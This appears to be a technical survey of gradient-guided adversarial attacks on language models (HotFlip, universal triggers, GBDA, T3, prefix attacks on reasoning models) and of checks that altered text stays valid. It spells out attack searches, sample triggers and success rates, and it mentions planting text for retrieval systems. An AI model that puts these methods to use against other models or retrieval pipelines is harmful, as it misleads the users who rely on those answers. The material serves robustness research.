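Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, derived this estimate from one-hot vectors. When token $a$ becomes token $b$, two entries of the one-hot vector $o$ change. The entry for $a$ falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for $b$ rises from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry, so the estimated change in loss is

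$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_a}$$

Since the embedding is $e = oW$, the chain rule gives $\partial L / \partial o_v = E(v) \cdot \nabla_e L$ for any token $v$. Substituting this for both tokens gives

$$\Delta L \approx \left(E(b) - E(a)\right) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

which is the linear score that Wallace and colleagues used to rank real tokens. Take the toy vocabulary again, this time with a steeper gradient of (1, −1) at "moved".

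| Token | Embedding minus that of "moved" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | (1.5, −1.2) | 2.7 |
| relocated | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 |
| moved | (0, 0) | 0 |
| fled | (−0.6, 0.7) | −1.3 |

"Chicago" again has the best score, although it breaks the sentence.

The estimate takes very little compute. A forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes its gradient at every position in the text. Multiplying these gradients by the embedding matrix scores every token at every position. A 150-token passage and a 30,000-token vocabulary allow about 4.5 million single replacements, and testing each one would take 75 minutes at 1,000 forward passes a second. *HotFlip*'s estimate is still in use for this reason. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack on systems that retrieve documents before answering, uses it to avoid one forward pass per vocabulary token.

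The ranking can be badly wrong, as with any linear estimate over such distances. Suppose the true change in loss is the estimate minus 0.8 times the squared distance between the two embeddings. "Chicago" has the best estimate, 2.7, but its squared distance from "moved" is 3.69. Choosing it would therefore change the loss by 2.7 − 2.95, or about −0.25, making the model slightly more accurate. A careful attack runs a forward pass on each of the top candidates and keeps the one with the highest actual loss. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make language models malfunction, criticises HotFlip for evaluating only one candidate per step. *GlitchMiner* also restricts its own search to nearby tokens, where the estimate is more accurate.

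A gradient's estimates also become less reliable as the text changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues handle this with a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts after each change and computes a new gradient for each. Making $r$ changes takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. With a beam of ten and ten changes, that is 100 of each, compared with about 450 million forward passes to test every replacement in the passage above. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that making changes one at a time can miss edits that work only in combination, such as a double negative. A wider beam helps only if the first part of the combination scores well enough on its own to stay in the beam.

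### Why characters were easier to attack than words

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time. They tested it on a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. HotFlip could replace, insert or delete up to 10% of an article's characters, but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong topic a confidence of at least 0.9. When the required confidence was 0.5, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

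The edits had little effect on how accurately people sorted the articles. Crowdworkers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier that reads whole words, they allowed a replacement only if the old and new words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech. They also did not allow the attack to replace stop words or swap one form of a word for another. With one or two replacements per review, the attack produced only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One example changed "good" to "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable".

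Part of the difference is that people can usually work out a misspelled word, so a character attack can make many changes without losing the meaning. Replacing a whole word can change the correct label, as when "good" becomes "bad", and a classifier that then changes its prediction is correct. The constraints that prevent such replacements leave few candidates. Stricter constraints also stopped most of TextFooler's attacks in Morris and colleagues' tests, so the constraints could account for most of the gap here too.

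The models also differ in how they represent words. A word-level model has a fixed list of embeddings and treats every unknown word as the same "unknown" token, while a character-level model computes an embedding for any string of letters. A single edit can move that embedding a long way. When "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals", and "local" was not among the top five. The two experiments used different datasets and different limits on the number of changes, so comparing them doesn't separate this effect from that of the constraints.

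### One trigger for many questions

Strict constraints protect the meaning of existing words, so a tester who only adds text to the context can drop most of these constraints, as AddAny does. Wallace and colleagues did the same when they searched for universal triggers. On SQuAD, these triggers make a model give a chosen answer to many different questions.

For "when" questions, they chose the answer "january 2014" in advance and searched for the tokens to put around it. The whole trigger has ten tokens and goes in front of the passage. The search minimises

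$$\mathbb{E}_{(c,q)}\left[L(\tilde{a},\; t + c,\; q)\right]$$

where $t$ is the trigger, $c$ a context, $q$ a "when" question and $\tilde{a}$ the target answer inside the trigger. $L$ is the usual loss for the start and end of an answer. Because it measures the loss on the wrong answer that the attacker wants, the attack tries to lower it.

1. Fill the free positions of the trigger with the word "the" and put it in front of every passage in a batch.
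2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger token and average it over the batch.
3. At the first free position, use HotFlip's estimate to list the 20 tokens that should lower the loss most.
4. Run the model on the whole batch with each of them, keep the five triggers with the lowest loss, and move to the next position.
5. Repeat the process on further batches.

With five triggers and 20 candidates for each, one position takes up to 100 runs over the batch, and the eight free positions take up to 800. Averaging over many examples makes the result universal, because a token that helps with only one question has little effect on the average. Keeping several triggers at once substantially improved the attack on SQuAD, but made little or no difference to attacks on classifiers.

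Wallace and colleagues ran the search on BiDAF with 2,000 held-out training examples. For "when" questions, the search returned the trigger "; its time about january 2014 when may did british". They put each trigger in front of passages from SQuAD's development set and counted a success only if the model returned exactly the target answer. They also tested three models not used in the search: QANet, which has a different architecture; a BiDAF model with context-dependent ELMo embeddings; and one that reads characters.

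Each cell below shows the success rate with only the target answer in front of the passage, then the rate with the full trigger.

| Question type | Target answer | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | january 2014 | 28.6% → 44.0% | 19.2% → 20.8% | 26.5% → 31.4% | 7.7% → 18.0% |
| Where | new york | 16.9% → 46.7% | 5.4% → 9.4% | 0.6% → 5.9% | 0.2% → 9.4% |
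| Who | donald trump | 13.8% → 48.3% | 14.5% → 21.9% | 1.0% → 4.2% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| Why | to kill american people | 0.6% → 31.6% | 3.2% → 14.2% | 12.9% → 49.7% | 0.0% → 20.6% |

Some of the apparent transfer has little to do with the search. QANet answered "january 2014" to 20.8% of "when" questions with the full trigger and 19.2% with only the date, so the words that the search found added only 1.6 percentage points. By contrast, the "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo model than on the BiDAF model it was made for.

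Wallace and colleagues also made triggers using two BiDAF models at once, hoping they would transfer better. On the ELMo model, the "where" trigger's success rate rose from 5.9% to 30.7%, but the "when" trigger's fell from 31.4% to 24.8%. Deleting tokens sometimes helped more. A shortened "why" trigger succeeded on 72.9% of questions with the ELMo model, which is apparently the source of the 72% in the paper's abstract. They chose which tokens to delete by querying the ELMo model, so this figure overstates how well a trigger would work on a model the attacker could not query.

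### Matching the type of answer

In one test, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so "When was the battle?" became "When?" The triggers' success rate on BiDAF rose to 100% for "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% for "why" questions.

When the question is only "When?", BiDAF picks the date in the trigger, "january 2014", over every other date in the passage. This isn't exactly a mistake, because a person given only the answer type couldn't know which of several dates to choose. With the full question, BiDAF still picks the trigger's date 44.0% of the time. The details of the question therefore do affect the answer, but for nearly half of the "when" questions they don't stop BiDAF from choosing a date surrounded by gibberish, which is a clear case of overstability.

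The particular date hardly matters. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "january 2014" with "april 2015" and kept the other tokens, the success rate was 45.3%. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" raised it from 46.7% to 49.2%. The surrounding tokens evidently work well with any answer of the right type.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether these tokens are simply words that often appear next to answers in SQuAD, as "because" does for "why" questions. They built triggers at random from the words most strongly associated with each type of answer. The best of 20 such triggers for "when" questions succeeded 29.1% of the time, barely more than the date alone. The order of the tokens also matters. Shuffling the words around the date in the "when" trigger made with two models lowered its average success from 39.4% to 21.2%, which is worse than using the date alone. Moving that trigger to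 the end of the passage lowered its success to 13.9%, although the "why" trigger worked slightly better there. Testing a trigger in only one position could therefore give a misleading result.

If type matching is the main weakness, a model that has to account for the rest of the question should be harder to fool. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) tested a model that matches each part of the question with a part of the passage. Every trigger lowered its score less than BERT's, and on "who" and "where" questions its score fell by only about 2%. But the paper suggests that the model also resists the triggers because their strange words get low alignment scores, a weakness that a fluent distractor would not have.

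The phrases are nonsensical partly because the search method updates each token separately (*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, 2026). *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) searches for more natural phrases and reports that triggers made for a recurrent sentiment classifier lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. Natural wording therefore doesn't prevent transfer, at least in classification.

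### Optimising probabilities instead of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, adjust all the positions in a text together. Their attack does not choose a token at each position until the end. Until then, it keeps a score $\Theta_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ at every position $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}{\sum_{u} \exp\left((\Theta_{i,u} + g_{i,u})/T\right)}$$

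The model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If "moved" and "relocated" each have a probability of 0.5, the toy embedding is (1.15, 0.35). This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attack can improve them by gradient descent.

The other two symbols keep the averages close to real words. $g$ is random noise, drawn again for each sample, and $T$ is a temperature. Suppose "moved" has a score of 2 and "relocated" a score of 1, both including noise. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.1, "moved" gets more than 0.9999, so the model receives almost exactly its embedding. Because of the noise, different tokens get the highest probability in different samples, and the attack has to find scores that work for most samples.

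The full objective has three terms:

$$\min_\Theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \, \text{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \, (1 - R)\right]$$

$\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is high while the model still scores the correct label highest, and reaches zero once a wrong label outscores it by a set margin. NLL is high if a language model assigns the text a low probability, which penalises clumsy wording. $R$ is BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with its most similar token in the new text, using embeddings that depend on the surrounding words. The two weights $\lambda$ determine how much fluency and similarity count.

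After 100 steps of gradient descent, Guo and colleagues draw actual tokens from the probabilities and run the model on the resulting text. They try up to 100 texts, because probabilities that work well on average can still produce a text that doesn't fool the model. This attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on the same kind of news articles that HotFlip attacked. They also optimised the probabilities on GPT-2 and submitted up to 1,000 of the resulting texts to BERT, without using BERT's probabilities or gradients. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries, not counting the work on GPT-2. BERT-Attack needed 213 queries to reach 10.6%.

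The fluency term produces clearly better English in Guo and colleagues' examples. Without it, one article about Turkey's talks with the European Union mentions "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the article mentions a "eurozone Union" that will open "accession talks with Barcelona". But naming Barcelona changes a fact, so a reading-comprehension question about who the talks were with would now have a different correct answer.

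Some of the attack's examples are doubtful even for the classifiers it was tested on. One task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. In one example, the first sentence is "You're the Desert Ghost", and the attack changes the second from "You're a living desert camel" to "You're a living desert animal". The original label was "contradiction", and it is not at all clear that this label still applies. The similarity term is only a penalty, so the attack can change the meaning if doing so lowers the rest of the objective enough. To adapt the method to question answering, a tester would need a loss for answer spans and a list of protected words, as in a query-based attack.

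The method can't insert or delete tokens. The tokenizer may also split the finished text into different tokens from the ones the method chose, but Guo and colleagues found that this affected only about 2% of tokens, and they measured accuracy after splitting the text again.

### Decoding a distractor from a grammar tree

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, attack reading-comprehension models by adding a whole sentence to the passage. For the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", they first write a statement with a false answer, "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." A parser then works out its grammatical structure as a tree, and an encoder network turns the sentence and its tree into vectors. The attack adds a perturbation $z^*$ to the encoded sentence $z$ and uses gradient descent to minimise

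$$\lVert z^* \rVert + c\, f(z + z^*)$$

where $f$ is low when the model chooses the false answer, and $c$ sets the balance between fooling the model and keeping the change small. A decoder network turns the result back into words, following the same tree. During the search, it produces a mixture of words so that the gradient can pass through, and at the end it picks the most probable word at each place. In this example, it wrote "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model changed its answer from "Jonathan Powell" to "Donald Trump".

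T3(WORD) perturbs the vector of each word, while T3(SENT) perturbs only the vector at the root of the tree, which represents the whole sentence. Either version can keep the false answer fixed or let the search alter it. On the 1,000 SQuAD questions that Jia and Liang used, F1 fell as follows.

| Attack | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 70.6 |
| AddSent | 52.6 | 32.0 |
| T3(WORD), fixed false answer | 47.3 | 23.6 |
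| T3(WORD), adjustable false answer | 33.2 | 17.6 |

Wang and colleagues also counted how often the model returned exactly the false answer. T3(WORD) succeeded for 43.4% of questions with BERT and 71.2% with BiDAF, compared with 1.4% and 21.2% for universal triggers. The comparison somewhat favours T3, because it optimises a new sentence for every question, while a trigger has to work on all of them. Still, the triggers' 1.4% success rate on BERT suggests that the high figures for BiDAF are a poor guide to results on newer models.

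Much of T3's strength comes from imitating the question, as AddSent does. When Wang and colleagues started with a random sentence instead of one made from the question, BERT's F1 fell only to 74.4.

T3 is less convincing on validity. To avoid contradicting the passage, it is supposed to reject any sentence that shares a word with the sentence containing the correct answer. This test is crude because two sentences can contradict each other without sharing a word. The printed examples also don't follow the rule consistently. For example, "Teachers on their group group Donald Trump" shares "teachers" with the answer sentence. The English is often this bad, although people preferred T3(SENT)'s wording to T3(WORD)'s in 69.5% of votes.

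Human F1 fell from 90.99 to 81.78 with T3(SENT) and 82.90 with T3(WORD). Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to breaking ties between annotators at random. Choosing the better answer in each tie would raise the T3(WORD) score to 89.17. But the same rule could also raise the score on the original passages, so some of the drop may well remain.

### Short prefixes in front of maths questions

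Gradient-guided searches also work on recent language models, and researchers have used them to test the safety training of chat models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied one to mathematical questions in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*. A latent reasoning model does its intermediate reasoning in a few continuous vectors, typically around ten, while an ordinary reasoning model writes its steps in words. Chen and colleagues put three or five tokens in front of a question and searched for the prefix that most raised the probability of a wrong answer relative to the correct one. They used gradients to list candidate tokens, as in HotFlip, and ran the model on a sample of the resulting prefixes at each of 30 steps.

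The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. CODI uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as its base model, and CoLaR uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Model | Form of reasoning | No prefix | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Words | 40.67% | 30.22% | 25.33% |
| CODI | Vectors | 56.00% | 7.78% | 3.89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Words | 77.33% | 60.67% | 61.44% |
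| CoLaR | Vectors | 27.33% | 0.67% | 0.22% |

A five-token attack removed 93% of CODI's original accuracy and 38% of Llama's. Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model more chances to correct an early mistake. Part of the gap could also come from the attack, because gradients pass directly through a chain of vectors but are interrupted when a model chooses a written word at each step. The gradients may therefore have guided the search less accurately against the models that reason in words. All the models are small by current standards.

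Numbers were particularly harmful to CODI. They appeared in 70.06% of the successful five-token prefixes for CODI, compared with 0.93% of those for Llama. When Chen and colleagues barred numbers from the three-token prefixes, CODI's accuracy fell to 26.00% instead of 7.78%.

A number in front of a math question might change the correct answer, so Chen and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to check for this. It flagged 1 of 168 three-token prefixes for CODI on GSM8K as possibly changing the answer, and none of the five-token prefixes for any model. No human repeated the check, but even a fairly high error rate could not explain a drop of 52 points.

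Chen and colleagues also tried 30 ordinary statements that contain numbers, such as "A week has 7 days." They used the same statements for every question instead of choosing them with gradients. On average, CODI still correctly answered 64% of the GSM8K questions it had originally got right, compared with 73% for Llama, 86% for DeepSeek and 32% for CoLaR. Irrelevant sentences that any user might type therefore caused many errors, though a search for the worst prefix caused far more.

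## Checking that the altered text keeps its meaning and grammar

An attack keeps the altered texts that change the model's answer. This favours invalid examples, because a good model should change its answer whenever the correct answer changes. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 questions and 50 of the results are invalid. If the model changes its answer on 80% of the invalid questions and 4% of the valid ones, the attack appears to succeed 78 times, but 40 of those successes are invalid. The 5% of edits that were invalid therefore produce more than half of the apparent successes. A tester has to check the successes themselves, not just a random sample of edits.

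### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues group the constraints that an attack might place on its altered texts into four types. They illustrate each type with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it. They found that TextFooler, the greedy synonym attack, violated three of the four in film reviews.

| Constraint | Version of the line that breaks it | Example from TextFooler |
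|---|---|---|
| Keep the meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" | "surprisingly romantic ride" → "surprisingly sappy motorbike" |
| Add no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" | "A grating, emaciated flick" → "A grates, lanky flick" |
| Overlap closely with the original | A version that garbles "compare" and spells "summer's" as "5umm3r's" | none given |
| Arouse no suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" | "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" |

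The "gonna" line keeps the meaning and is acceptable informal English, but a reader who knows the period would suspect that somebody had changed it.

Overlap is the easiest constraint to measure but the least informative about validity. The one-word change in the "winter" line makes the question about a different season, while most people can still read "5umm3r's". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people still gave a review its original label, although reviews with more changes looked more suspicious.

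Attackers try to preserve a text's meaning because this usually preserves the correct output. Morris and colleagues mention an exception, a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In question answering, it is more common for the meaning to change while the correct answer stays the same, because a passage can lose or gain many facts without affecting the answer to a particular question.

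### Human ratings and stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes to a text preserved its meaning. They did not ask how similar the two texts were, since people may call texts similar just because only a few words differ. They required an average of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, so neither attack met the threshold.

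In another test, judges saw a mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, and guessed which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a free grammar checker, LanguageTool. In their comparison with genetic search, the stricter thresholds stopped most of TextFooler's attacks. The table shows the results against a BERT classifier before and after these changes.

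| Reviews | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Judges also found the altered Rotten Tomatoes reviews harder to spot, and their accuracy fell to 58.8%.

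The table doesn't show how many of the 71 in every 85 successes lost on IMDB were invalid, because a strict threshold also rejects good replacements that score badly. Most of the fall on Yelp is due to the word threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, success rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%.

Some convincing examples passed the check. The classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". No reader would take the edited sentence as praise, so this is a real case of oversensitivity. But the same edit could be invalid in question answering, because it may change the expected answer from one title to several, as when "Which film did he direct in 1990?" becomes "Which films did he direct in 1990?"

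### What the automatic checks miss

How well the thresholds work depends on how accurate the scores are. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tested the word score, the sentence score and the grammar checker separately on news articles.

Word similarity mostly fails on words with several senses, because it compares two words without looking at the sentence. In "I highly recommend it", the word "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and "commend" is a synonym. "Urge" is a synonym only when "recommend" means to advise, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives another example. A film review says something "resembles a bad high school production of grease", meaning the musical, and a genetic attack replaced "grease" with "lubrication".

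Chiang and Lee measured how well a similarity threshold separates synonyms that match the original word's sense from other kinds of replacement. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing. They took their word vectors from TextFooler, which uses vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart.

| Replacements to filter out | Area under the curve |
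|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The last figure is below 0.5 because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of word form, so we should expect edits like "film" to "films" to survive.

Sentence similarity doesn't reliably detect a synonym with the wrong sense, even though the encoder reads the surrounding words. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. Even substituting random common words usually left it above 0.80, and many attacks accept anything above about 0.85 or a still lower limit. Encoders tend to give similar vectors to any two sentences that share most of their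 words. Comparing only a window of seven words on each side of the edit, as TextFooler does, makes the score somewhat more sensitive than comparing whole texts. If whole SQuAD passages are compared, changing a single date will probably hardly affect the score.

The grammar checker LanguageTool misses most errors in verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to a wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of altered reviews, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%.

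Morris and colleagues report that none of the texts from the stricter attack contain new grammatical errors, but they counted the errors with LanguageTool, the same program that had filtered the texts, which weakens the result. Chiang and Lee read some of these texts and found that many contained verbs in the wrong form.

### Is a dictionary too strict?

Chiang and Lee also checked replacements against WordNet, starting with PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet but ignores which sense a word has in the sentence. Of its 26,600 replacements in 4,140 altered articles, only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to another sense of the word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

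Methods that don't use a dictionary did worse. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word from each of three sources. TextFooler's word vectors supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense per list. BERT supplied 0.14 when the original word was visible and 0.08, or about one per 375 candidates, when it was masked. In a typical list, at least 27 of the 30 candidates were neither synonyms in any sense, nor antonyms, nor forms of the original word.

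These figures probably overstate how many replacements are invalid. Software decided which sense each word had, and when it chose wrongly, a good synonym could be counted as a mismatch. WordNet's synonym sets also leave out broader words that would be harmless replacements. If a passage says "She finished the sonata in 1802" and a tester replaces "sonata" with "piece", the answer to "When did she finish it?" is still 1802. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the candidates outside WordNet's categories. They defend WordNet as a minimum requirement because a word that isn't a synonym is less likely to fit, and they point out that a listed synonym can still be wrong in context.

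In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants labelled each review as positive or negative. Their labels suggest that some attacks damage the text much more than others.

| Source of the review | Share given the original label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE (replacements from BERT) | 55.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% |

Reviews altered by TextFooler did almost as well as unaltered ones, even though the word vectors it uses rarely supply a dictionary synonym. Yet people rated TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. Its edits evidently changed what many reviews said without changing whether the reviewer liked the film. BAE's result is close to chance, and one of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. In the review that mentions the musical, BAE changed "bad" to "great", and the classifier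 then labelled the review positive.

People gave 28.1% of the altered reviews a different label from the original, but they also disagreed with the recorded label for 11.2% of the unaltered ones. The attacks can therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

A dictionary is too strict for counting how many examples an attack has spoiled. It works better for choosing replacements, where rejecting a few good words does little harm. Even then, the result from reviews doesn't apply to question answering, where the answer can depend on a single word.

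### Does the text look altered?

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether a computer had altered each review. Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. Unclear meaning seems to be a strong cue, since they suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they rated least clear, compared with 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

If raters can only answer yes or no, a typing error and a nonsensical sentence count as equally suspicious. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) therefore collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews on a scale from 1 (certainly written by a person and unaltered) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The original reviews averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. Ratings of reviews altered by TextFooler (2.24) and the genetic attack (2.23) were not significantly different from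 those of the originals. Reviews altered by BAE averaged 2.68, and those altered by an attack that misspells words averaged 2.55.

These results look much better for the attacks than those of Dyrmishi and colleagues. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, raters suspected 27% of altered reviews and 17% of originals. Tonni and colleagues consider this implausibly low and prefer to count every score above 1. That gives 71% for altered reviews, which is closer to the earlier 60.3%, but 61% for originals, far above the earlier 21.4%. The gap between altered and original reviews is 10 points with either cut-off, compared with 39 points in the earlier study. The two studies used different attacks and asked different questions, so a suspicion rate means little without the rate for originals from the same study.

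Individual ratings are also noisy. Three people rated each of 315 reviews, and all three gave the same score for only 43 of them. A tester can't replace the raters with a similarity score, because suspicion was almost unrelated to every measure of similarity that Tonni and colleagues tried. The strongest correlation was −0.138. A model trained on the ratings did better, and its predictions correlated with human scores at 0.515. Tonni and colleagues used this model to constrain TextFooler and compared 23 pairs of altered reviews, chosen from those with high predicted suspicion. In 18 pairs, most judges thought the constrained version looked more like human writing.

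### Attackers who do not need natural text

Some of this checking may be unnecessary, since many attackers don't care how their text looks. Tonni and colleagues cite an argument from 2022 that someone evading a filter for offensive language only needs readers to understand the insult. Morris and colleagues give the example of a person who shares an illegal PDF. Its readers know that somebody has altered it and don't mind, as long as it says the same thing. By contrast, a phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince its reader.

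The objection is right about grammar and whether the text looks suspicious, which matter only if the attack depends on a human reader. In question answering, someone might plant text on a web page for a system to retrieve, expecting no person to read it. A test of that threat can include gibberish, but a test meant to predict errors in ordinary use can't, although it should include the typing errors that real users make.

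The objection doesn't apply to the requirement that the recorded answer stay correct. Whatever an attacker wants, the tester needs a correct answer on record to tell whether the model made a mistake.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Human checks are slow, so recent tests often ask a language model whether an edit preserved the meaning. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, counted an edit as acceptable if the expected answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to reach it. They added typing errors to multiple-choice questions, deleted common words such as "of", and merged or split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 of the results and rejected only five, where the edit had damaged something essential, such as the phrase "greater than".

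Three experts judged 35 questions for each of the 24 combinations of benchmark and edit, 840 in all, and agreed with GPT-5 on 94.0%. This high agreement may not mean that GPT-5 is good at detecting damaged questions. If those 840 questions were among GPT-5's 2,400, GPT-5 had rejected at most five of them, so in at least 45 of the roughly 50 disagreements the experts must have found damage that it missed. The true share of damaged questions would then be about 5%, rather than the 0.2% that GPT-5 found, and a judge that approved everything would also have scored about 94%. A useful test of a judge needs many more edits that change the answer.

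Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate its own paraphrases. Its rating matched the rounded human average for 83.3% of them. But people gave about 98% of the paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5, so matching them was easy. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ratings was only 0.447.

Faghih and colleagues likewise used GPT-4.1-mini both to write paraphrases and to judge them. They added a second check by a separate model, which made it less likely that a paraphrase would pass just because GPT-4.1-mini had failed to detect its own mistake.

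The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between verdicts when the instructions were reworded, even though human annotators had confirmed the rewordings described the same task. A tester should therefore try several wordings and send any example with mixed verdicts to a person.

### A checking procedure for question answering

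Suppose the passage says that Tesla moved to Prague in 1880 and to Budapest in 1881. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the recorded answer is "Prague". The tester can check an altered version in four steps.

1. **Does the evidence survive?** Find the sentences that support the answer and confirm that they still state the necessary fact. If an edit changes "moved to Prague" to "wrote to Prague", the answer is still in the passage but the evidence is gone.
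2. **Is there still exactly one correct answer?** If the question now says "in the early 1880s", Budapest is correct as well.
3. **Does added text supply another answer?** "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881" does not. "Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880" does, and a model that answers "Chicago" has made no clear mistake. For gibberish, check whether a reader could piece together an answer from neighbouring words.
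4. **Do people answer as before?** Give the altered version to people who have seen neither the original nor the recorded answer. Let them reply that there is no answer or more than one. Give the original to different people, because some questions are faulty before anyone edits them.

A program can do part of the first step by searching for the recorded answer, but this isn't enough. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with versions from Wikipedia's edit history and kept a passage only if all the recorded answers to at least one question still appeared in it. They then took 210 cases in which an edit had turned at least one model's correct answer into a wrong one. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, found that people could still answer correctly in 86% of these cases. The other 14% had passed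 the search even though people could no longer answer correctly. An automated attack could easily do worse, because Wikipedia's editors were mostly trying to improve the text.

The sentence containing the answer deserves the closest reading. Among the answerable questions in Wu and colleagues' comparison, that sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where every model stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of cases where a model failed. Only a reader can tell which of those failures may be due to lost evidence and which to oversensitivity.

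If there are too many successful attacks for people to check, they can check a random sample instead. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of questions and people accept 86 of 100 sampled successes. The corrected success rate is 0.40 × 0.86, or about 34%, with a sampling uncertainty of about 3 points either way.

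## Measuring how far altered text lies from the training data

An altered question can keep its correct answer and still be unlike anything the model was trained on. If the model then fails, that may reveal little about how it handles ordinary questions. Researchers measure how unusual a text is in several ways, but the results often conflict because each method compares the text with something different.

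### Five measures and what they compare

Most of these measures come from work on classifiers.

| Measure | What it compares the text with | Natural text that can also look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The text a language model learned from | A passage full of rare names |
| Word frequency | Word counts in the classifier's training set | A review with specialist vocabulary |
| Highest probability | Nothing, since it is the classifier's own confidence | A review that mixes praise and criticism |
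| Mahalanobis distance | The classifier's embeddings of its training examples | A review on an uncommon subject |
| Distance to a learned surface | A surface fitted to embeddings of natural text | Any text that the surface fits badly |

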